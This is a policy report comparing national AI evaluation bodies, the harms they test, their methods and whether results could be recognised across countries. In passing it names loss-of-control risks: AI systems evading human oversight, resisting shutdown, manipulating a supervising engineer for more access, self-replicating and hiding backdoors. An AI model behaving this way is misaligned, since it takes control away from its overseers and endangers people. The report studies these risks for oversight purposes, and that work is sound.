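# What national AI evaluation bodies test, and whether countries can recognise each other's results

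## What evaluation bodies produce and what it means to recognise it

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, to provide evidence about the harm it could cause. Companies that develop large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, test their own products. Since late 2023, governments have also set up public bodies that test AI systems or set the tests for others. These evaluation bodies cover different harms. Some concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which means an AI system acting outside human direction in ways people cannot readily stop or correct. Others also test for bias, privacy, political content or threats to social stability.

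Developers offer the same models in many countries, so one government might want to rely on a test that another has already run. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, argues that it is inefficient and often prohibitively expensive for a company to prove a product safe by ten metrics in ten jurisdictions. Governments have long dealt with this problem for other goods by agreeing to accept one another's tests. Whether they could do the same for AI depends first on what the evaluation bodies produce.

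### The bodies and their Network

The newest kind of evaluation body is the technical institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described the British, American and Japanese examples as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The American institute, part of the federal measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name matches President Trump's campaign to rename AI "Super Intelligence" (discussed in Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super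 Intelligence' Matter?*).

A bad result in a regulator's test can have legal consequences for the company, whereas an institute can only report a bad result. The European Union's AI Office, which opened in early 2024, enforces legislation but also does much of an institute's work. It has a safety unit, evaluates general-purpose models and represents the EU among the institutes.

Standards committees, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, write requirements and test methods for others to apply. NIST does some of this work alongside its testing. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), NIST invited comments on voluntary practices for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (November 2026), it did the same for studies of uplift, the improvement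 in a person's performance at a task when an AI system helps.

In older industries, private laboratories do much of the testing, and a separate authority accredits them, which means checking that each one is competent. AI has private testers too, but the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors that the companies select. It proposes a new organisation to accredit and fund evaluators. The word "entirely" overlooks the government institutes, but the concern about private testers is harder to dismiss, because they have a reason to please clients who can go elsewhere. Private firms also build tests with public bodies. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry risk, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI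 benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Nine countries and the EU coordinate their work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network). The countries are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, launched the project at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the Network began that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CSIS notes that Italy and Germany had signed the founding statement, but Kenya became the tenth member. The Network took its present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. By then the British and American institutes had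 dropped "safety" from their names.

Neither China nor India is a member, and the list had not changed when the Network met in Seoul in July 2026. China's absence seems deliberate, since NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) includes countering "authoritarian influence" among the American aims in taking part. Several of the models the American institute has publicly assessed are Chinese, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but Chinese authorities have no part in the Network's discussion of methods.

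The founding statement included plans for joint research, shared information, common best practices and the exchange of tests. The activities CSIS identifies in it do not include accepting a partner's result in place of one's own.

### From a harm to a decision

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model would help criminals break into computer systems. It first chooses a specific harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, and works out how a measurable capability, such as a coding skill, could lead to it. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls this risk modelling.

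"Skill at hacking" is too vague to test, so the institute must define what it will measure. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the Network's first guidance for third-party testers, recommends a precise operational definition. Such a definition also limits the claims that a result can support. One workable definition is the ability to turn a given software vulnerability into a complete attack. The ExploitBench benchmark measures that ability, and the British and American institutes reported results on it in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). UK AISI has found that performance varies greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area does not show that a model lacks skill in the others.

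The evaluator then builds a test or picks an existing one. UK AISI often uses "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model receives a set of tools and must find a marker hidden in a target computer system. For some harms, evaluators have to use a stand-in, because directly testing whether a model can cause large-scale damage would itself be dangerous. Experts then have to show that the stand-in tracks the real capability, which is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure.

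To run a model, an evaluator must choose the prompt, the tools, how much reasoning to allow, and whether to leave the developer's safeguards on. Elicitation is the effort to get the model's best performance. If the evaluator does too little of it, the score will understate what a determined user could achieve. If the evaluator refines the prompts on the same tasks that produce the final score, the score will be too high. NAAIMES therefore suggests three separate sets of tasks: two to five tasks for first exploration, some 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent, which the evaluator should not look at during tuning, for the reported result.

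Evaluators then grade the model's answers. A program can check whether the model found the flag, but written answers need a human expert or a judge model (a second language model that marks them against a rubric). NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare the judge model's marks with human ones on a sample. Even pass-or-fail tasks require a rule for combining attempts. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent try, the probability of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 5, this is 0.67. Two institutes could therefore correctly report 20 per cent and 67 per cent for the same model on the same task, if one reports the success rate per try and the other the chance of at least one success in five tries.

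The score then has to be compared with a threshold, a level above which somebody should act. Suppose the model solves 40 of 100 tasks. The usual approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or roughly 30 to 50 per cent. Given the same result, a country with a threshold of 60 per cent could let the model through, while one with a threshold of 20 per cent could object to it. A country with a threshold of 45 per cent would need to test the model on more tasks to tell whether it was above that level. These thresholds are invented. UK AISI said it was still working towards real ones, with the results that would count as crossing them fixed in advance.

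The last step is the decision to release the model, hold it back or add safeguards, which a developer or a regulator makes. The Network's guidance explains how to plan, run and debug a test, but leaves interpreting the results, and therefore this decision, out of scope. France's institute, INESIA, recommends that evaluators begin by asking which decision their work will inform and which results would change the next step, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

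### What another country could accept

A foreign authority could accept the output of any of these steps. Accepting the output of a later step leaves the authority less to do but requires it to trust more of the other body's work.

| What it accepts | What it takes on trust | What it still does itself |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the model's answers, logs and scores | The tester ran the test as recorded | Interprets the data, sets a threshold, decides |
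| Method: the tasks, settings and grading rules | The test measures the harm in question | Runs the test, sets a threshold, decides |
| The tester's competence | The tester will do sound work on any test within its field | Chooses the test, sets a threshold, decides |
| Certificate | The product met a stated requirement | Decides whether that requirement is enough |
| Decision | The other authority's judgement | Little beyond watching for later problems |

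Even accepting another body's data requires a good deal of openness. NAAIMES asks evaluators to keep full logs and record the model version, provider, code and every relevant setting, because without these others may be unable to interpret or reproduce the result. Network members agree that evaluations should in principle be repeatable, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, but have not settled how much evaluators should share. Canada's institute favours openness about aims and methods, but not about sensitive material, such as test data on cyberattack or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards. A foreign authority may therefore never see the tasks used to test for the gravest harms, and would have to rely on the competence of the people who ran them.

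Trade officials distinguish between harmonisation, equivalence and mutual recognition, which are easy to confuse. For example, country A might require electric kettles to have a switch that turns them off when they boil dry, while country B requires a fuse that melts before the base can catch fire. If A and B replace their two rules with a single one, that is harmonisation. If B concludes that A's switch prevents the same fires and admits kettles that have one, B has made a finding of equivalence. Mutual recognition is an agreement under which each country accepts specified tests, certificates or decisions made in the other. In a narrow version, both countries keep their rules, but a laboratory in A tests kettles for B's fuse, a laboratory in B tests them for A's switch, and neither country repeats the other's tests. Harmonisation alone would not prevent repeat testing, because B could adopt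 A's rule word for word and still distrust A's laboratories.

CSIS hoped for common definitions and procedures for evaluating AI. Each government could then set its own threshold according to its tolerance for risk, as governments do in car and aviation safety.

Whichever arrangement two countries choose, four conditions bear on whether one can use the other's result:

1. The test covers the same harm that the receiving country wants to control.
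2. The method is valid and repeatable.
3. The receiving authority trusts the tester.
4. The threshold is acceptable to the receiving country.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A faultless cyberattack test run by a trusted ally is no use to an authority that needs to know whether a model discriminates against some job applicants. The fourth condition is unnecessary if the authority accepts only data or a method, because it can then apply its own threshold.

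### Findings and certificates

Most of the institutes publish findings, which are reports of what a tester observed, and do not issue passes or certificates. A certificate is a statement that a product meets a specified requirement, and the issuer is accountable for it.

UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) says that the institute is not a regulator, that its goal "is not to designate any system as 'safe'", that its feedback comes with no warranty of accuracy, and that it is not responsible for developers' release decisions. The institute later explained that the science was too young for independent evaluations to work as certification. Testing has developed since these early statements, but the Network's July 2026 guidance did not cover interpretation, and guidance without it still falls well short of certification.

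In an early evaluation, UK AISI asked a series of language models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2021 and 2023. This is evidence of fast progress, but a foreign regulator cannot tell from it whether 60 per cent is too high, because the institute set no limit for accuracy.

The American institute works in much the same way. NIST said in 2024 that the institute planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements under its agreements with them that year. Its present remit is based on voluntary agreements and standards, and includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so it is unlikely to issue compulsory certificates. Its findings come closest to an official decision in government purchasing, where, according to NIST, an agreement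 with the General Services Administration provides for evaluation during procurement.

CSIS suggested that developers could one day tell customers that a model had passed an institute's tests, and compared the institutes with the US agency that crash-tests cars and rates them out of five stars. Such a rating informs buyers without banning anything, but it relies on the product sold being the same as the one tested, which is less certain for AI models than for cars. NAAIMES warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. UK AISI lists software updates, new tools and further training among the changes that could call for a fresh test. A certificate would therefore have to specify the version, provider and safeguards it covered, and might lapse within months.

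An agreement between two institutes to honour each other's certificates would therefore cover almost nothing at present. The institutes could offer each other data, methods and the work of competent staff, but they would have to agree which of these to recognise before they could write terms for accepting it.

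## Which harms each body is told to test

Whether a foreign test covers the right harm depends first on which harms each body is told to test. These lists appear in very different kinds of document. The British list comes from ministers and the institute's own research agenda, and most of the American one comes from a statement by the Commerce Secretary. The European list is in a code of practice under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and Japan's is in a guide for companies. A minister can rewrite an announcement far more easily than the EU can amend a law, and both the British and American lists narrowed in 2025.

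### The United Kingdom

The British institute began with a broad remit. When it launched in November 2023, the government promised that the institute would explore risks ranging from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to humanity losing control of AI completely. Its founding document listed four subjects for evaluation: dual-use capabilities (skills that serve both peaceful and harmful ends), societal impacts, the safety and security of AI systems, and loss of control.

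On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the harms that the new name referred to: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work on these crimes with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The announcement also stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

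Kyle gave several reasons. He told the conference that the institute's staff "are not politicians – nor should they be", and so they should not decide what counts as bias or discrimination. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, and that the public expected such an institute to concentrate on them. His department would remain responsible for bias, through its work on AI assurance and a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, he added that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had.

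Critics disputed that last point. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the original mandate. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, insisted that it had focused on security from the start, but Fortune (2025) pointed out that it had earlier addressed societal issues too. The critics have the stronger case, since the government itself had named bias when it launched the institute.

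The larger objection was that nobody else would do the work. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, was "deeply concerned" that the new scope explicitly excluded bias. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he warned that a whole range of harms could go unaddressed, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, took the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military and security uses of AI. It objected that the models' own cyber vulnerabilities make such uses a threat to national security.

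A tester can measure a difference in treatment without deciding whether it is unfair. Kyle was right that somebody has to make that decision and that it is political. But an institute could report that a model scores otherwise identical job applications differently when the applicant's name changes, and leave ministers to judge the result, as it already does for weapons and cyberattack. The Fairness Innovation Challenge does not fill the gap, because it funds teams that develop remedies for bias and does not test the newest models before release.

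In practice, the institute works on more than the February announcement suggested. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* has six risk domains:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, which covers chemical and biological risks
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems, including those that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight
- societal resilience, meaning risks that arise as AI spreads through the economy and society
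- human influence, meaning the use of AI to manipulate, persuade or deceive people

In the agenda, the institute also says it favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes worse, and that a government research body is best placed to work on. Bias in hiring tools would probably not meet the second criterion, because a simple model can discriminate as much as an advanced one. This is a more convincing reason for leaving bias out than Kyle's claim of continuity.

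The AI Security Institute's published work matches the agenda fairly well. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* has chapters on loss of control and societal impacts, and it has published a large study of AI persuasion in *Science*. For criminal misuse, it has asked models for help with crimes such as embezzlement and recorded how often they complied. It keeps its plans for dual-use science out of the published agenda, although in October 2026 it reported on safeguards for biological models.

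Loss of control has since become more prominent. Kyle's letter had already raised the possibility of risks from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the government will consider changing a cyber security bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight. The institute is also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

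Ministers have also promised the institute a significant role in shaping technical standards (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published the same day, explains that some risks now emerge during development, before there is a finished model to test. The institute wants to contribute to best practice rather than impose requirements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, would also like it to help private testing firms become trusted providers. They describe its current remit as that of a security research body and think ministers would have to make a conscious political decision to widen it. Restoring bias to the remit would presumably require such a decision too.

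### The United States

The American institute also started with a wider list of harms. Its strategic vision of May 2024 covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" centre. Lutnick's reason, quoted by CIO Dive, was that national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation.

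Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that the institute would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and would also investigate "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI systems. The new list no longer includes individual rights and does not mention loss of control. The words "such as" leave room for other harms, but "demonstrable" seems to favour those already supported by evidence.

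The mandate NIST published under the institute's newest name keeps this list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Part of the list applies only to adversaries' systems, which the institute examines for backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to gain access or change behaviour) and other covert, malicious behaviour. Kyle, by contrast, told the British institute to test models "wherever they come from". The American mandate also includes work largely unrelated to harm, such as comparing American systems with foreign ones and tracking which countries adopt them.

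In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House put political content back on the American list by telling the institute to study whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points or censor their answers. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its general framework for managing AI risk. So the United States dropped one kind of test for social harm and added another for Chinese models.

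In June 2026 the White House gave the most consequential cyber test to other agencies. Its executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities. These agencies also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the order gives NIST only a consulting role. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the three agencies must also design a voluntary framework to go with the process. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects that assessments under the order may build on the institute's existing evaluations.

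The institute's mandate covers only unclassified evaluations, so a foreign partner could discuss cyber testing with it and still not learn what score the American government considers dangerous.

It has also become less clear who decides what the institute works on. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and that, six months earlier, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the institute. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) then said that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which carried the same Associated Press investigation, said the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

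It still publishes guidance for others. Later in November it released its draft on measuring uplift, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027, and NIST also lists its practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of models. The second document deals with a subject close to loss of control, but does not make loss of control part of the mandate. Neither document reports how a particular model performed.

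### The European Union

The EU's list tells developers what to assess, and the AI Office checks their work. It is in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers choose whether to sign the Code. Those that sign it and make the most capable models must always assess four "specified systemic risks":

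- **CBRN:** making it significantly easier for people to cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, or making the results worse.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

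Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They start from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples within these types, including risks to non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, the environment and democratic processes. The developer lists the risks its model might pose, using what it knows about the model, incidents with similar models and information from the AI Office. It then considers the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. Those risks go through the same analysis as the four specified risks.

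Suppose many banks build the same model into their lending software. Its developer would find non-discrimination among the examples and look for incidents in which similar models treated some groups of borrowers worse than others. It would also ask whether the harm depends on the model's advanced capabilities and whether it could spread through the products of many companies. If the developer answered yes, it would have to assess discrimination as thoroughly as cyberattacks. But the developer makes the first judgement, and two developers with similar models could reach different conclusions.

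The compulsory list in the first draft, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. In the third draft, from March 2025, the experts moved discrimination to a list of additional risks for developers to consider, despite protests from civil society groups. The AI Act helps explain the move, because it defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. The British institute's criteria lead to much the same result, but the EU's wider process can bring discrimination back for a particular model, while the British minister excluded it by name. The AI Act also has separate rules about discrimination for uses such as recruitment and credit.

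The AI Office is building its own capacity to check this work. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical help worth about €9 million. Four of the six contracts matched the four specified risks, one covered tools for evaluating agents, and one covered "sociotechnical" risks, which suggests that the Office intends to look beyond the compulsory list.

### Japan

Japan's AI Safety Institute approaches the subject from the position of a company that wants to offer a trustworthy product. Its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety*, published in September 2024 and revised in March 2025, is voluntary guidance for businesses that develop or provide systems built on language models. It has ten perspectives:

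1. Control of toxic output
2. Prevention of misinformation, disinformation and manipulation
3. Fairness and inclusion
4. High-risk and unintended use
5. Privacy protection
6. Security
7. Explainability
8. Robustness
9. Data quality
10. Verifiability

The last four describe qualities of a good system more than harms. A company might check whether its system gives stable answers to unusual inputs, or whether it keeps records that would let someone else examine it later. The institute drew the perspectives from principles in the Japanese government's AI guidelines for business, including fairness, privacy, security and transparency, so bias was on the list from the start.

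The guide has no separate heading for weapons. It puts information that would help terrorists or criminals under toxic output, along with offensive language, and loss of control is not among its ten perspectives. A company could follow the whole guide without finding out whether its model would resist being shut down. A developer that assessed only the EU's four specified risks, however, might not learn whether its model treats men and women alike.

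### Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, France, Kenya and India

**Korea** opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024. The science ministry asked it to deal with risks from the technical limitations of AI, human misuse, and the potential loss of control. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis and the tasks of analysing risks and developing evaluation methods, but leaves largely open which particular harms to test.

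**Singapore** made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in 2024. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a regulator that also promotes the technology industry, has published more specific lists of what to test. Its testing framework, AI Verify, includes fairness, security and human oversight among its principles. A later starter kit for testing applications built on language models focuses on faults a business customer would notice, such as invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of private data and vulnerability to hostile prompts. The authority has also organised a red-teaming exercise covering nine Asian countries, in which people deliberately tried to make models show cultural bias.

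**Canada** set up its institute, CAISI, in November 2024 to study the risks of advanced AI and ways to reduce them. The American institute used the same initials until 2026. The Canadian institute's research programme has funded work on bias against speakers of different dialects and on protecting courts from AI-generated evidence. It also supports the British institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The work it supports therefore covers both social harms and loss of control, but funding research on a harm is not the same as testing models for it.

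**Australia** announced its institute in November 2025. Its remit covers "upstream" risks, which arise from how developers build and train models, and "downstream" harms, which people experience when they use the models. That could cover almost any of the harms in this section.

**France** created INESIA in January 2025 by linking four existing organisations, including its cybersecurity agency and its national testing laboratory. INESIA analyses systemic risks to national security, supports AI regulation, and evaluates the performance and reliability of models.

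**Kenya**'s national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 deals mainly with infrastructure, data, skills and ethical use. It does not list harms to test for.

**India**, which is outside the Network, announced an institute in January 2025 that shares work among universities and other partners. Its early projects included reducing bias, protecting privacy and auditing algorithms, and a later round added deepfake detection. The government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 list a wider set of risks: malicious use, discrimination, poor transparency, systemic risks, loss of control and threats to national security. In the same guidelines, the government calls for a way of assessing risk that reflects Indian conditions, so India may not want to adopt another country's list unchanged.

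For several of these countries, joint exercises show more about which harms are tested than the founding documents do. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the UK and the European Commission took part in two such exercises in 2025. One tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, for risks such as privacy breaches and help with crime. The other tested AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information.

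### China

China gives content and frontier risks to different bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads on content. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and a national standards committee known as TC260 turned them into detailed requirements. The current version, the standard GB/T 45654-2025, has applied since November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

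| Group | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert the state or undermine social stability | 8 |
| Discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, sex or age | 9 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property | 5 |
| Violations of other people's rights, including privacy | 7 |
| Failure to meet the needs of particular services, such as accuracy in sensitive fields | 2 |

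The Chinese list includes bias and privacy, which the American institute's list omits. It has no separate groups for weapons, cyberattack or loss of control.

In China, a loose set of organisations works on dangers such as weapons and loss of control. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign institutes, includes Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, among others. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory published tests of models for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception, self-replication and other dangers. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, covers weapons and loss of control as well as bias and privacy.

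Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, offer a recent view from this group. Zeng represents the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Ó hÉigeartaigh is at the University of Cambridge. They led the work for the World Internet Conference, which also assessed how ready 24 countries are to govern AI. They sort frontier risks into five areas:

- misuse and crime
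- information integrity
- critical systems
- social cognition and structural risks, including effects on jobs and education
- catastrophic and existential risks, mainly loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities

They consider the first three the most pressing, because these already cause harm. For catastrophic risks, they recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before release, with thresholds set in advance. Western institutes would find much of this familiar. But the report leaves out military uses and does not represent the position of any country or institution, so it is better evidence of what Chinese specialists discuss with foreign colleagues than of what any Chinese authority must test.

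### The lists side by side

The table gives the strongest mark that applies to each harm. "Required" means the harm is on the list a body works from or gives to developers, even if they are free to ignore it. "Tested" means the harm is not on the list, but the body has tested for it or joined an exercise that did. "Mentioned" means an official document, a funded project or an expert report names the harm, but the body has not tested for it. "Absent" means none of these applies.

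| Body | CBRN | Cyber-attack | Loss of control | Manipulation | Bias | Privacy | Political content or social stability | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Required | Required | Required | Required | Absent | Tested | Required | Required |
| US institute | Required | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required | Absent |
| EU AI Office | Required | Required | Required | Required | Mentioned | Tested | Mentioned | Tested |
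| Japan | Mentioned | Tested | Absent | Required | Required | Required | Absent | Tested |
| Korea | Absent | Tested | Required | Absent | Absent | Tested | Absent | Tested |
| Singapore | Absent | Tested | Absent | Absent | Required | Required | Absent | Tested |
| Canada | Absent | Tested | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Tested | Absent | Tested |
| Australia, France, Kenya | Absent | Tested | Absent | Absent | Absent | Tested | Absent | Tested |
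| India | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Absent |
| China: content rules | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required | Required | Required | Absent |
| China: frontier-risk bodies | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |

Cyberattack is the most widely covered harm. Every member of the Network either lists it or has taken part in a test for it, and Chinese laboratories test for it too. Privacy comes next, largely because of the joint exercises, and only the American institute doesn't cover it. Fraud follows a similar pattern, although only the British institute has it on its own list.

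Britain, the United States and the EU require tests for CBRN, and Britain, the EU and Korea require them for loss of control. That is fewer than the prominence of these harms at international summits would suggest. The bodies differ most on bias, which is standard on the Japanese, Singaporean and Chinese lists, optional in the EU, and missing from the British and American lists. The British and EU lists are the most alike, since both require tests for CBRN, cyberattack, loss of control and manipulation.

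A harm marked "absent" may still be tested. For Korea, Australia, France and Kenya, "absent" often means only that the document was written in general terms, and their institutes may test for more than they have announced. A country may also assign a harm to a different authority. Britain has a data protection regulator and an equality commission, and another part of NIST has long measured whether face recognition systems make more errors for some groups than for others. A foreign government that wants results on bias may therefore have to ask a body other than the AI institute.

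### One word, several harms

Two bodies marked in the same column can also be testing for different things. The EU's definition of CBRN covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas the British and American lists name only chemical and biological ones. A British result could therefore meet the chemical and biological parts of a European requirement but not the other two.

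The meaning of "security" varies more. In the British institute's name, it means protecting the country and its citizens from serious threats and crime. In the Japanese guide, it means protecting the AI system itself from attackers who could make it leak confidential data or stop working. The American mandate uses the word in both senses. In Chinese, *anquan* means both safety and security, and a standard with that word in its title deals largely with what a model may write. The meaning of "safety" varies just as much. In Japan it includes fairness and privacy, while the British government dropped the word from its institute's name when it ruled out work on bias.

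These bodies use "manipulation" in at least three senses. The EU is concerned with models that could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful people. Japan groups manipulation with false information, so a test there may partly measure accuracy. Britain's AI Security Institute studies persuasion under human influence, but it also lists manipulating humans among the skills that might help an AI system evade control. In that case, the target might be a single engineer who supervises the system. A study of how far a chatbot can shift voters' opinions would not show whether it could persuade that engineer to give it more access.

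The tests in the column for political content and social stability differ the most. Britain is marked there because it studies how society copes as AI spreads, and its institute has no role in judging what a model may say. The United States checks a rival's models for a foreign government's influence. China requires developers to prevent content that its own government considers a threat to the state. If the American and Chinese authorities asked the same model the same question about Taiwan, an answer that passed one test could fail the other.

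## How weapons, cyberattack and loss-of-control risks are tested

The British institute tests models for weapons, cyberattack and loss-of-control risks, and the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories with the most capable models to assess all three. A foreign result on these risks is therefore more likely to cover the harm another country wants tested than one on bias or political content. Agreeing on the capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards or should not be released, is harder.

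Developers write most of these thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the safety policies of twelve companies and found capability thresholds in nine. The EU's Code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, and California's SB 53 law requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds, but neither sets the level. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, but most companies describe their thresholds in words, so someone has to judge whether a test score meets them. Anthropic's lower threshold for CBRN weapons, for example, was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use them.

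### Question sets and uplift studies

In the simplest test, the evaluator asks the model a set of questions and reports the share it answers correctly, usually beside the score of human experts. The AI Security Institute wrote two private sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Experts, mostly with PhDs, scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. Models first matched the experts in 2024, and by late 2025 the best model scored roughly 61 per cent in biology, about 1.6 times the experts' score.

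A model could outscore expert biologists on paper and still be of little use in a laboratory, so the institute also asks models to write complete protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Judge models mark each protocol out of ten, and a mark below five means the protocol lacks something essential. The institute then had some protocols tried in a laboratory to check whether those with good marks worked.

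An uplift study measures how much a model helps people do a task. One group of volunteers attempts the task with the model's help, another uses a baseline such as web search, and the evaluator compares their success rates. In the institute's study, non-experts with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those using only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect was large even at the low end. However, the volunteers only wrote protocols, and many people who can write a workable protocol could not carry it out.

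The choice of baseline also affects the result. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry concerns how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with what would be expected without generative AI. If a later study let its comparison group use a search engine with AI-written summaries, the same model would seem to add less.

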